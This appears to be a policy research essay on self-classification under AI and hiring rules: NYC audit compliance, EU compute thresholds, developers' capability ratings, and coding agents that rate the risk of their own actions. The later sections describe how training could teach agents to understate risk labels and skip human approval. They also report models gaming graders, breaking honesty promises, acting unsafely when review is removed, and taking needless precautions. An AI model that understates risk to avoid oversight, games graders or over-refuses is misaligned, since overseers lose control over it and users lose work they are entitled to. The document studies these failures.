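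- it has posted the documents where they are hard to find.

They call this uncertainty "null compliance". It arises because nobody knows how many employers should have posted an audit, so the 14 audits cannot be converted into a compliance rate.

The 14 audits are consistent with almost any compliance rate. If the law covered only 14 of the 267 employers, all of them complied. If it covered 20%, or about 53 employers, 74% of those failed to post an audit. If it covered half, 90% failed to. Searching more websites would give a more precise count of audits but would not show how many employers the law covered. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) later found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, but that count doesn't show how many employers were covered either.

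Any register that relies on self-classification has no entry for a system that nobody declares. The American federal inventory is slightly better because it includes uses that agencies consider low-risk, so outsiders can at least question those labels. But it also omits any use that an agency fails to report. A 2026 state audit of New York City's AI governance drew attention to the city's reliance on its agencies to self-report their tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

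Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, because the city's rules are narrow. Two employers using identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give it. The 26 are a small, self-selected group, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law would probably not have replied.

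One employer reported that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers that had given up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Such decisions would lower the number of audits even if no employer understated its use of the tools.

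The best evidence of strategic behaviour concerns employers that had already accepted that the law covered them. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The published audits fit this account. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects or favourably scores one group by the rate for the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt a discrimination inquiry. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, whereas the auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level.

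An employer with a bad audit therefore has more to fear from publishing it than from the city's fines, because applicants could use the figures to sue for discrimination. Staying silent is worth much more to the employer than the price of an audit. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, since those with fair tools may have been more willing to have them audited. An employer that withholds an audit hasn't necessarily misclassified anything, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that has declared itself exempt.

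### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has powers that the students lacked, but it hardly used them. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

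The department reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems.

But the state's auditors examined companies that had posted an audit, most of which had therefore accepted that the law applied to them. The 17 problems the auditors found concern how well those companies complied. An employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it had no posted audit to review, so the comptroller's work doesn't show how common understatement is.

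The city has since promised changes that could reach such employers. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It also reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and automated decisions among its priorities. A demonstration would show what a tool does, but the department would still need to ask recruiters how much weight they give the result, and to select for review some employers that have published nothing.

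### How people classify when they have nothing to gain

Agencies and employers bear the consequences of their own classifications, so their records reflect both confusion and self-interest. The employees whom Schnitzer and colleagues studied had much less at stake, because no high-risk duties applied when they used a web questionnaire to classify real projects, such as software that detects fights in train camera footage. Their difficulties are therefore better evidence of honest confusion.

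Researchers watched 11 of them at work. Of those who answered a follow-up survey, only half felt confident using the tool without help. People found systems with one clear purpose easier to classify, while those whose systems had many functions or were still in development struggled to say exactly what they were classifying.

Of the 21 users who reported difficulties when working alone, nine cited the question of whether EU product law required an outside body to assess the system or the product it was part of. To answer it, a user has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 separate laws. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that unsure users may go ahead with a wrong answer, and that the final classification would then not show they had been unsure.

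Honest errors on this question can also push classifications downwards. A system enters the high tier when its provider recognises that one of many conditions applies, and a person who has never heard of a relevant law will usually answer "no". California's first inventory may have failed in the same way, because officials did not recognise that their own systems met the definition.

Honest errors can place more systems too high than too low, because far more systems belong in the lower tier. In the earlier example, 80 hiring tools rank applicants and 920 do not. If users overlook the rule for 20% of the 80, they place 16 tools too low. If they wrongly apply it to 2% of the 920, they place about 18 too high. A surplus of low classifications is therefore weak evidence of strategic underreporting unless a researcher knows how people with no stake in the result would have classified the same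 systems.

Support materials were popular, especially definitions and worked examples, which users opened most often. Links to the legal text helped them least. Only six of the 67 who worked alone clicked to see an expert's contact details, but the availability of an expert received the highest rating in the survey afterwards. The study did not measure accuracy, and every participant had access to support, so the results don't establish that support made the classifications more accurate. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hanif and co-authors that focused on accuracy, but it tested a draft of the AI Act that lawmakers later changed.

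Experts have also struggled to classify systems. In 2023, Germany's appliedAI initiative sorted 106 business AI systems using the drafts of the Act then available. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. If providers had declared 18% of these systems high-risk, they might all have been honest and correct, or they might have understated the risk of more than two-thirds of the high-risk systems.

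## Training-compute thresholds and developers' own risk ratings

The experts at appliedAI could not classify 40% of their systems, partly because the AI Act's use-based criteria require judgement. A tier based on training compute should cause fewer disputes, because anyone with the developer's records can repeat the calculation. It is also the AI tier best suited to a bunching test. Developers of the largest models also rate them on their own capability scales, and those ratings depend on judgement too.

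### How the compute tier works

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate a model's training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips (N), the training time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed the developer achieves (U). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days.

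The other method suits most large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises later.

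A provider whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission decides whether to accept this argument. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider and keep the extra duties in force while the Commission considers the case. They also rule out the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. By contrast, the provider of a hiring tool can decide for itself under Article 6(3) that the tool doesn't belong in the high tier.

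Providers that understate their compute would therefore mostly do so by not reporting a model at all. If the Commission finds an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

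The sum need not be exact. The guidelines accept any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. If an inspector later found the higher figure, it would show that the model belonged in the upper tier, but it would not show that anyone had lied.

Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. All developers must publish a basic report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic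 risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The amendments that aligned it with California's law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The $500 million line is an ordinary size threshold, like the Italian ones. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under the line by splitting itself into affiliates. But few companies with training runs that large are likely to have revenue close to $500 million, and a cluster of two or three just below the line would not prove that they were avoiding it.

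### Do models cluster below the line?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models through mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It found another 22 that probably fall below that threshold but might not. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, which leaves roughly 290 between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

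Six of the 33 models are just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They include Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, and Pangu Ultra, from China's Huawei. If developers were avoiding the EU's upper tier, this range should be empty.

That is weak evidence of honesty, though. All 33 models predate August 2025, when the duties began, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The developers of these six models had little reason to avoid crossing the threshold when they planned their training runs, and some may not have been thinking about the EU.

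The count of six models above the threshold is also uncertain. Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because it assumes the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. Using the company's figure would leave five models above the threshold and add one just below it, where bunching would appear.

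Most of the other estimates are no more certain. In its main database, Epoch AI labels its best records "confident", meaning accurate to within a factor of three. "Likely" records may be off by a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. Even with a "confident" estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵.

When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates a language model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch checked this method on models whose training compute was already known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The two test models closest below the EU threshold were wrongly placed above it. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵. Errors of this size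 would make a sharp cluster of models just below the threshold look like a slight excess on both sides of it.

Erben and colleagues report that developers of language models typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their chips' peak speed. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and training time could therefore still misestimate the training compute by a factor of three.

### What a clustering test would need

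Suppose the measurements were perfect and, without any avoidance, six models would fall just below the threshold and six just above. If developers moved two of the upper six below it, the split would be eight to four, which chance alone often produces. A researcher using the usual 5% standard would need a split of at least ten to two, so the test would miss the avoidance unless at least four of the upper six moved. Even if half of them did, the researcher would not detect it.

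More models would make it easier to detect developers moving models below the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. They projected total spending on compute and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. If the share of models just above the threshold stayed the same as in Epoch's list, about 30 of the 165 would be in that range. If another 30 were just below the threshold, at least nine models would have to move from the upper group to the lower one before a perfect test could detect the shift.

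The counts so far are consistent with the forecast but are weak evidence for it. Epoch's database had around 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 by the middle of that year. Reaching 165 would take about 38 new models a year from then on, up from a rate of about 26 a year in the first half of 2025. Kumar and Manning expect the rate to rise every year, so this gap isn't evidence against their forecast. Some of the recorded growth may also come from Epoch finding older models late.

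The number of models the EU will oversee may also differ from the forecast. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the European market and that companies may keep others out because of the rules. But the number could be higher, because a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can acquire duties of its own, and the forecast excludes such models.

Rapid growth in training compute also weakens the test for bunching. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that kept to this trend and released a model every nine months would use more than three times as much compute for each model as for the last. Its models would usually go from well below a threshold to well above it, with none close to it. The largest training run for which Epoch gives a figure, for xAI's Grok 4, took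 about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. The leading developers are now far above that threshold, so any bunching there would have to come from smaller ones.

Undisclosed compute also makes a bunching test harder. Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. If developers near a threshold are more reluctant than others to publish their figures, the data will lack the models that matter most to the test. The Commission is better placed, since each notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. But providers below the threshold don't notify, and the test needs figures from both sides of it.

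A change in the threshold could do more to show whether developers avoid it than a few extra years of data. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can do this but had not done so by July 2026. If it did, a researcher could check whether models disappeared from just above the new threshold and reappeared just above the old one. That pattern would be much harder to explain by chance or commercial reasons. But California and New York already use 10²⁶, so any avoidance at that level could be a response to American law.

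### Why less compute need not mean less risk

How well a compute threshold assigns tiers depends on how closely training compute tracks capability. More compute generally makes a model more capable, so a developer that cuts it substantially sacrifices capability. This makes compute harder to game than a description of intended purpose. A small cut near the threshold sacrifices much less, because 10% of a model's compute corresponds to only about three weeks of growth in frontier training compute at its recent pace.

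Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine how developers can make models more capable without a matching rise in the compute that a law counts. Developers can build on existing models, refine a model after its main training, or let it do more computation each time it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that lawmakers should adjust their counting rules to cover these techniques. They also say that current estimates of how much compute the techniques save come from experiments that were not designed to measure this, so regulators would have to choose the size of any adjustment with limited evidence.

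All of this was invented for commercial reasons, not to escape regulation. A smaller model costs less every time a customer uses it, and developers compete to get more out of the same chips. According to the company, Inflection-2.5 used less compute than the threshold and still outperformed a predecessor that used about 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods are enough to explain this, but on a bunching chart the model would look like a case of avoidance.

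Erben and colleagues accept that compute has become less correlated with capability as developers put more effort into post-training. They still regard it as the best measure available before release. They also warn that every definition of which compute counts gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count. That would be avoision, and it could not be detected from the reported compute, which would be correct.

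Outright misreporting is probably less of a danger for training compute than for Telegram's user count, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and chip suppliers, cloud companies and staff all know something about it. The bigger risk is that a developer reports a truthful figure for a model that is more capable than the figure implies. The EU can designate models below the threshold to deal with that situation, but it needs evidence about what the model can do, and most of that evidence comes from the developer.

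### Developers' own capability scales

The largest AI companies were rating their models' dangerous capabilities before any law required it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows multiple tiers of thresholds. The developer therefore both defines the scale and rates its own models on it, which leaves more to the developer than self-classification under the AI Act does.

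OpenAI published its scale, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Its two main levels are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

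Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow the same basic idea. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections of its AI Safety Level 3, mainly because of the risk that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for that level, though it had not established that it had. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes "critical capability levels" and relies on early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

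Such scales have no agreed number or test for "many" systems or "novel" strategies, so two competent evaluators could choose different levels from the same results. The company also decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when to stop.

Whether a developer has followed its own safety framework can depend on how one requirement is interpreted. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level, and had therefore broken California's new law. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It had not found that ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it was confident that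 it had complied.

The dispute was about a second rating, for autonomy. OpenAI accepted a High rating for cybersecurity but not for autonomy, and so took on fewer duties than its critics thought the cybersecurity rating required. OpenAI may well have read the rule as intended, but outsiders could not settle the matter because the company had written the rule, designed the tests and judged the results.

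California's law is of limited help in such cases. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. As with Article 80 of the AI Act, a developer is legally safer if it can defend a low rating as a misreading of the scale than if it plainly lied, and a vague scale makes that defense easier.

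### When OpenAI rated a model high

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High. The company said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitoring the model for risky actions even during training. The announcement put the company under heavier obligations before any outsider could have contradicted a lower rating.

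An outside test gives the rating some support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the released GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, Elite. On these results alone, someone who wanted a lower rating could have argued that Astra did not yet exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

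That argument would apply only to the first of the two routes to Critical. A model that planned and carried out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected network would qualify under the second, even if it had not solved an Elite challenge.

The theory of self-reporting suggests several reasons for a developer not to underrate its model here. Underrating was likely to be detected, because government testers and security firms were going to examine the model, and a cyberattack either works or fails. A rating of High would therefore have been awkward to defend a few months later. A developer that underrates a model's ability to help with biological weapons, or to escape human control, is less likely to be contradicted so clearly.

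The wording of the rule also affects which tier a model gets when the evidence is uncertain. If a company must show that a model is dangerous before moving it up a tier, every doubt keeps the model in the lower tier. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved models up because they could not show that the models were safe enough to stay in the lower tier. Their approach resembles the EU's presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, except that no authority holds the companies to it. A company could still claim to have ruled out a capability after a weak test.

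A high rating can also benefit the developer, because customers, investors and governments may take it as a sign that the model is unusually powerful, and companies that defend networks may want such a model. This makes a developer more like the British firms that register for VAT voluntarily than like the provider of a hiring tool. OpenAI may not have been seeking publicity, but because a high rating can attract it, the rating doesn't prove candour in the way that admitting a fact that could only hurt the developer would.

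The Critical label also restricted OpenAI less than the name suggests. It did not commit OpenAI to keep Astra from the public, and the announcement already mentioned deploying such models "responsibly and broadly". The company that writes the scale decides what each level requires, so it can relax inconvenient duties and still rate its models accurately. Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone looking for strategic behaviour has as much reason to examine those revisions as the ratings.

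One company's rating in one field is not enough to establish how often developers rate themselves too low. Astra was also an easy case in one respect, because its results were so far beyond its predecessor's. A harder test of honesty would be rating a model that only just reaches a level, in a field where outsiders have no good tests, shortly before a launch the company depends on for revenue.

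## AI agents that label the risk of their own actions

Some coding agents label the risk of their own actions, and the label determines whether a person must approve an action before it runs. An agent working on a user's computer may rate its actions hundreds of times a day, too often for anyone to review each one. By contrast, a developer rates a new model once, before release, and outside testers may later contradict the rating.

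### From label to approval

Cline uses the model's risk label, a flag called requires_approval, only for terminal commands. Other settings control whether the agent may edit files, browse the web or use outside tools. The user has two switches for commands, "Execute safe commands" and "Execute all commands". Every command needs approval when both are off, and every command runs without it when both are on. The flag therefore matters only when the first switch is on and the second is off. In that setting, deleting files, installing packages and moving files commonly need approval. Moves are included because they can overwrite other files.

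In OpenHands, the model picks a risk level instead of answering yes or no. Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the model decides to delete a folder of old backups. According to OpenHands, the action then passes through these steps:

1. The software has already added a required field, security_risk, to the details the model must supply whenever it uses a tool that can change something.
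2. The model writes the delete command and fills in the field in the same output.
3. The software reads the level and stores it with the action.
4. The security analyzer, the component that reports how risky an action is, returns the level the model chose.
5. The confirmation policy compares the level with a threshold, which is HIGH by default. If the model wrote HIGH, the run pauses until the user approves or rejects the deletion. If it wrote LOW or MEDIUM, the software deletes the folder.

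The user has to set up both the analyzer and the policy, because the analyzer alone doesn't cause any pauses.

The default threshold makes understatement easier than the names of the levels suggest. OpenHands defines MEDIUM as "moderate security impact, review recommended", but an action with that label runs without review. The model therefore only has to understate the deletion's risk by one level to avoid a pause, and "moderate" is easier to defend than "safe". It can't avoid the pause by leaving the risk undetermined, because an UNKNOWN label also pauses the run.

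The project's documentation is inconsistent about which model writes the label. In the steps above, the acting model writes it, but the user guide also says that the analyzer uses "a separate LLM to avoid conflicts with the main agent". A label from a second model would not be self-classification. Elsewhere, the same guide says that the analyzer "asks the model itself" and warns that someone can manipulate the model, which fits the steps above.

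The organisation that uses the agent can also influence the labels by rewriting the risk guidelines that OpenHands inserts into the model's instructions. A company that wants fewer interruptions could tell the model that deleting backups is low-risk. If the model then labelled a deletion LOW, it would be following its instructions correctly, and the company would be responsible for understating the risk.

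### How training could lower the labels

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This process can teach a model to give its actions low risk labels without any intent to deceive.

Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and waiting for approval costs 0.1. The grader catches a false low label with probability q and deducts 1 point. For a risky action, an honest high label then earns

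1 − 0.1 = 0.9

and a false low label earns, on average,

1 − q

An honest label earns 0.9, while a false label earns 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the grader catches it. The false label therefore earns more whenever the grader catches fewer than one in ten. For example, it earns 0.98 if q is 0.02 and 0.85 if q is 0.15.

The arithmetic is the same as for a firm that weighs its saving against the expected penalty, but a model, unlike a firm, doesn't have to understand the comparison to act on it. Attempts with low risk labels score better, so the training update makes those labels more common, even if the model has never represented the approval rule.

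How fast the false labels spread depends on how common they are at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for this under GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task with one another. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the gain in a behaviour's weight from each batch of attempts is

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the group average, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The gain is measured on a logarithmic scale. If attempts with false low labels score g above the others, they score (1 − π)g above the average, because the average includes them. The gain is therefore proportional to π(1 − π)g. When 1% of attempts contain a false label, the behaviour spreads about 4% as fast as when half of them do. A model that starts with almost no false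 labels might finish training before they become common.

GRPO can also raise the detection rate needed to keep labels honest. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group finish the task, but four have a false low label. If the grader catches none of the four, they score 1 and the other twelve score 0.9. GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the group average by the spread of scores within the group, so a gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 0.01 if nothing else varies.

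When the grader catches one false label, that attempt's score of 0 widens the spread of scores, which reduces the penalty for that attempt. Averaged over all possible outcomes for such a group, training still reinforces false labels at q = 0.15, although they score lower on average than honest ones. Training starts to discourage them only when q passes about 0.26. This calculation applies when the attempts differ only in their labels. If some also fail the task, the spread is already wide and the break-even point moves back towards 0.10.

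### When training affects the labels

Training can teach a model to underreport risk only if the model's labels vary. If it marks every deletion as high-risk, it never receives the better score that a low label would have brought.

Training puts direct pressure on an agent to lower its risk labels only if the labels affect its reward. If the training software approves every request at once, an honest high label doesn't reduce the reward, so there is no such pressure. But the pressure can be much stronger than in the example. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. In such an environment, q is zero. If the software also pauses on high labels and nobody is there to approve the action, the task never finishes, and the agent loses the whole point for an honest high label instead of a tenth of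 it.

Similar selection continues after release. *Alignment by Socialization* gives the example of a customer who assigns the next job to whichever copy of an agent completed the last one. If customers favour agents that finish without interrupting them, agents that label fewer actions as risky will get more work.

Labels can change even when they have no effect on the score, if they tend to occur with something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) adapts George Price's equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In language models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely followed the observed changes.

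For example, suppose a model makes 200 attempts at tasks that each involve one risky action. In 100 attempts it works boldly, finishes 70 tasks and labels 60% of the risky actions low. In the other 100 it works cautiously, finishes 50 tasks and labels 30% low. Across all 200 attempts, 45% of the labels are low, but among the 120 finished attempts, 57 are low, or 47.5%. If training reinforces the finished attempts, low labels become more common even though the grader never checked the labels.

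### How often agents miss a risk

A label can also be too low because the model didn't notice the risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with nine language models and 328 cases from simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they were important.

Each model faced the same situations in three forms:

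| Test | What the model had to do | Passed, range across models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether an action is risky, given a short abstract description | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether a full record of the run contains a risk | 60.3–88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | Continue the run from just before the risky action | 4.8–25.6% | 13.3% |

Labeling its own actions puts a model somewhere between identification and execution. It has to judge a concrete action, but the action is its own and it is trying to finish a task. If a model missed 22% of risks when labeling its own actions, as the models did on average in the identification test, and its errors were independent, a job with five risky commands would have a 71% chance of running at least one without approval.

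The test has no safe cases, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything risky would have got a perfect score on the first two parts. Tang and colleagues also built the cases from runs in which an agent had already acted unsafely, so the execution results probably make the models look worse than they would in ordinary work. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it didn't shrink among the stronger models tested, but all of the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far less capable than current ones.

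When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5's pass rate on the execution cases rose from 18.3% to 55.2%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved much less, from 4.9% to 16.5%. The wording of an agent's risk guidelines may therefore affect its labels considerably, and more in some models than others.

Newer models do better, but they still miss risks. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by stopping recorded runs at a critical moment and asking each model for its next thought and action. Three of the tested models then judged by majority vote whether each action was safe.

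The frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked. When there was none, and the agent should have stopped, asked or proposed something else, the rate rose to 26.8–40.0%. For general open-weight models outside that group, it was 57.9–82.6%. In the most common type of unsafe case, the model treated the request as routine in its written reasoning and then carried it out. This suggests that the model missed the risk more than that it concealed it, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

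In one part of their study, Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. In 45 of them (52.3%), the model's action was now unsafe. When they instead increased the number of people or items affected, 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) became unsafe.

This doesn't necessarily mean that agents behave worse when nobody is checking. The same action can be safe behind a confirmation prompt, because a person can still stop it, and unsafe if it runs automatically. In some of the 45 cases, the model may have done the same thing both times without adjusting for the missing check. In others its behaviour did change. For example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had authorised this in advance and become unavailable.

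Both patterns would matter when a model labels the risk of its own actions. A model that relies on a later check may rate an action's risk too low, and the low rating then removes that check.

The judging was also imperfect, as panels of model judges agreed with people on 78.6% of a validation sample about whether an action was safe. The judges showed little sign of favouring their own companies' models, since replacing them with an outside judge changed the share of actions rated safe by at most two percentage points. Judging errors or ordinary variation between runs could have changed some cases from safe to unsafe. But they should have affected the cases with more people or items at a similar rate, so they probably explain no more than about a third of the 52.3%.

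### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could understate risk in more situations than one that has only picked up a habit of understating it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the first tendency reward-seeking and study it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike as long as the grader rewards honesty.

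Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

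| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise in nearly 87% of runs before it read any of the documents, so those about task completion barely changed its behaviour, while those about honesty changed it a great deal. Capability training had apparently left the model acting as though only completion counted, and changing its belief about the grader was enough to reverse that.

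If labels work the same way, a model might label its actions honestly when it expects someone to check the labels, and understate the risk otherwise. A developer who tested the labels openly would then find nothing wrong. Højmark and colleagues show that models can recognise such set-ups. In one transcript, a model explained that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Training a model to cheat made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86.

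The main results come from a single training run, and none of those versions of o3 had the safety training that a released model gets. The rise over training also varied between the 14 coding evaluations that Højmark and colleagues used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by the online author vigji (2026), applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. One project on one model can't overturn the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

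*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether task variety has this effect.

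A habit of marking deletions as safe helps a model only in tasks that involve deletions, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps in every task. The second habit could also lead the model to enter lower ratings in a risk field it never saw in training. If the hypothesis about varied training is right, the narrow version of the problem should be more common in agents trained on a few kinds of task, and the broad version in agents trained on many.

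### Evidence that agents are too cautious

The evidence so far suggests that labels will tend to be too low. But Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, found a strong tendency toward excessive caution. They gave eight recent models coding tasks in which the instructions or files made a particular precaution unnecessary. For instance, the user might have said that a decision was final, or the project might already run its tests automatically. The models took needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs.

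Each task had two versions, identical except that only one included the fact that made the precaution unnecessary. The models took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without that fact and 24.2% of runs with it. They responded to the evidence, but only about half as much as they should have.

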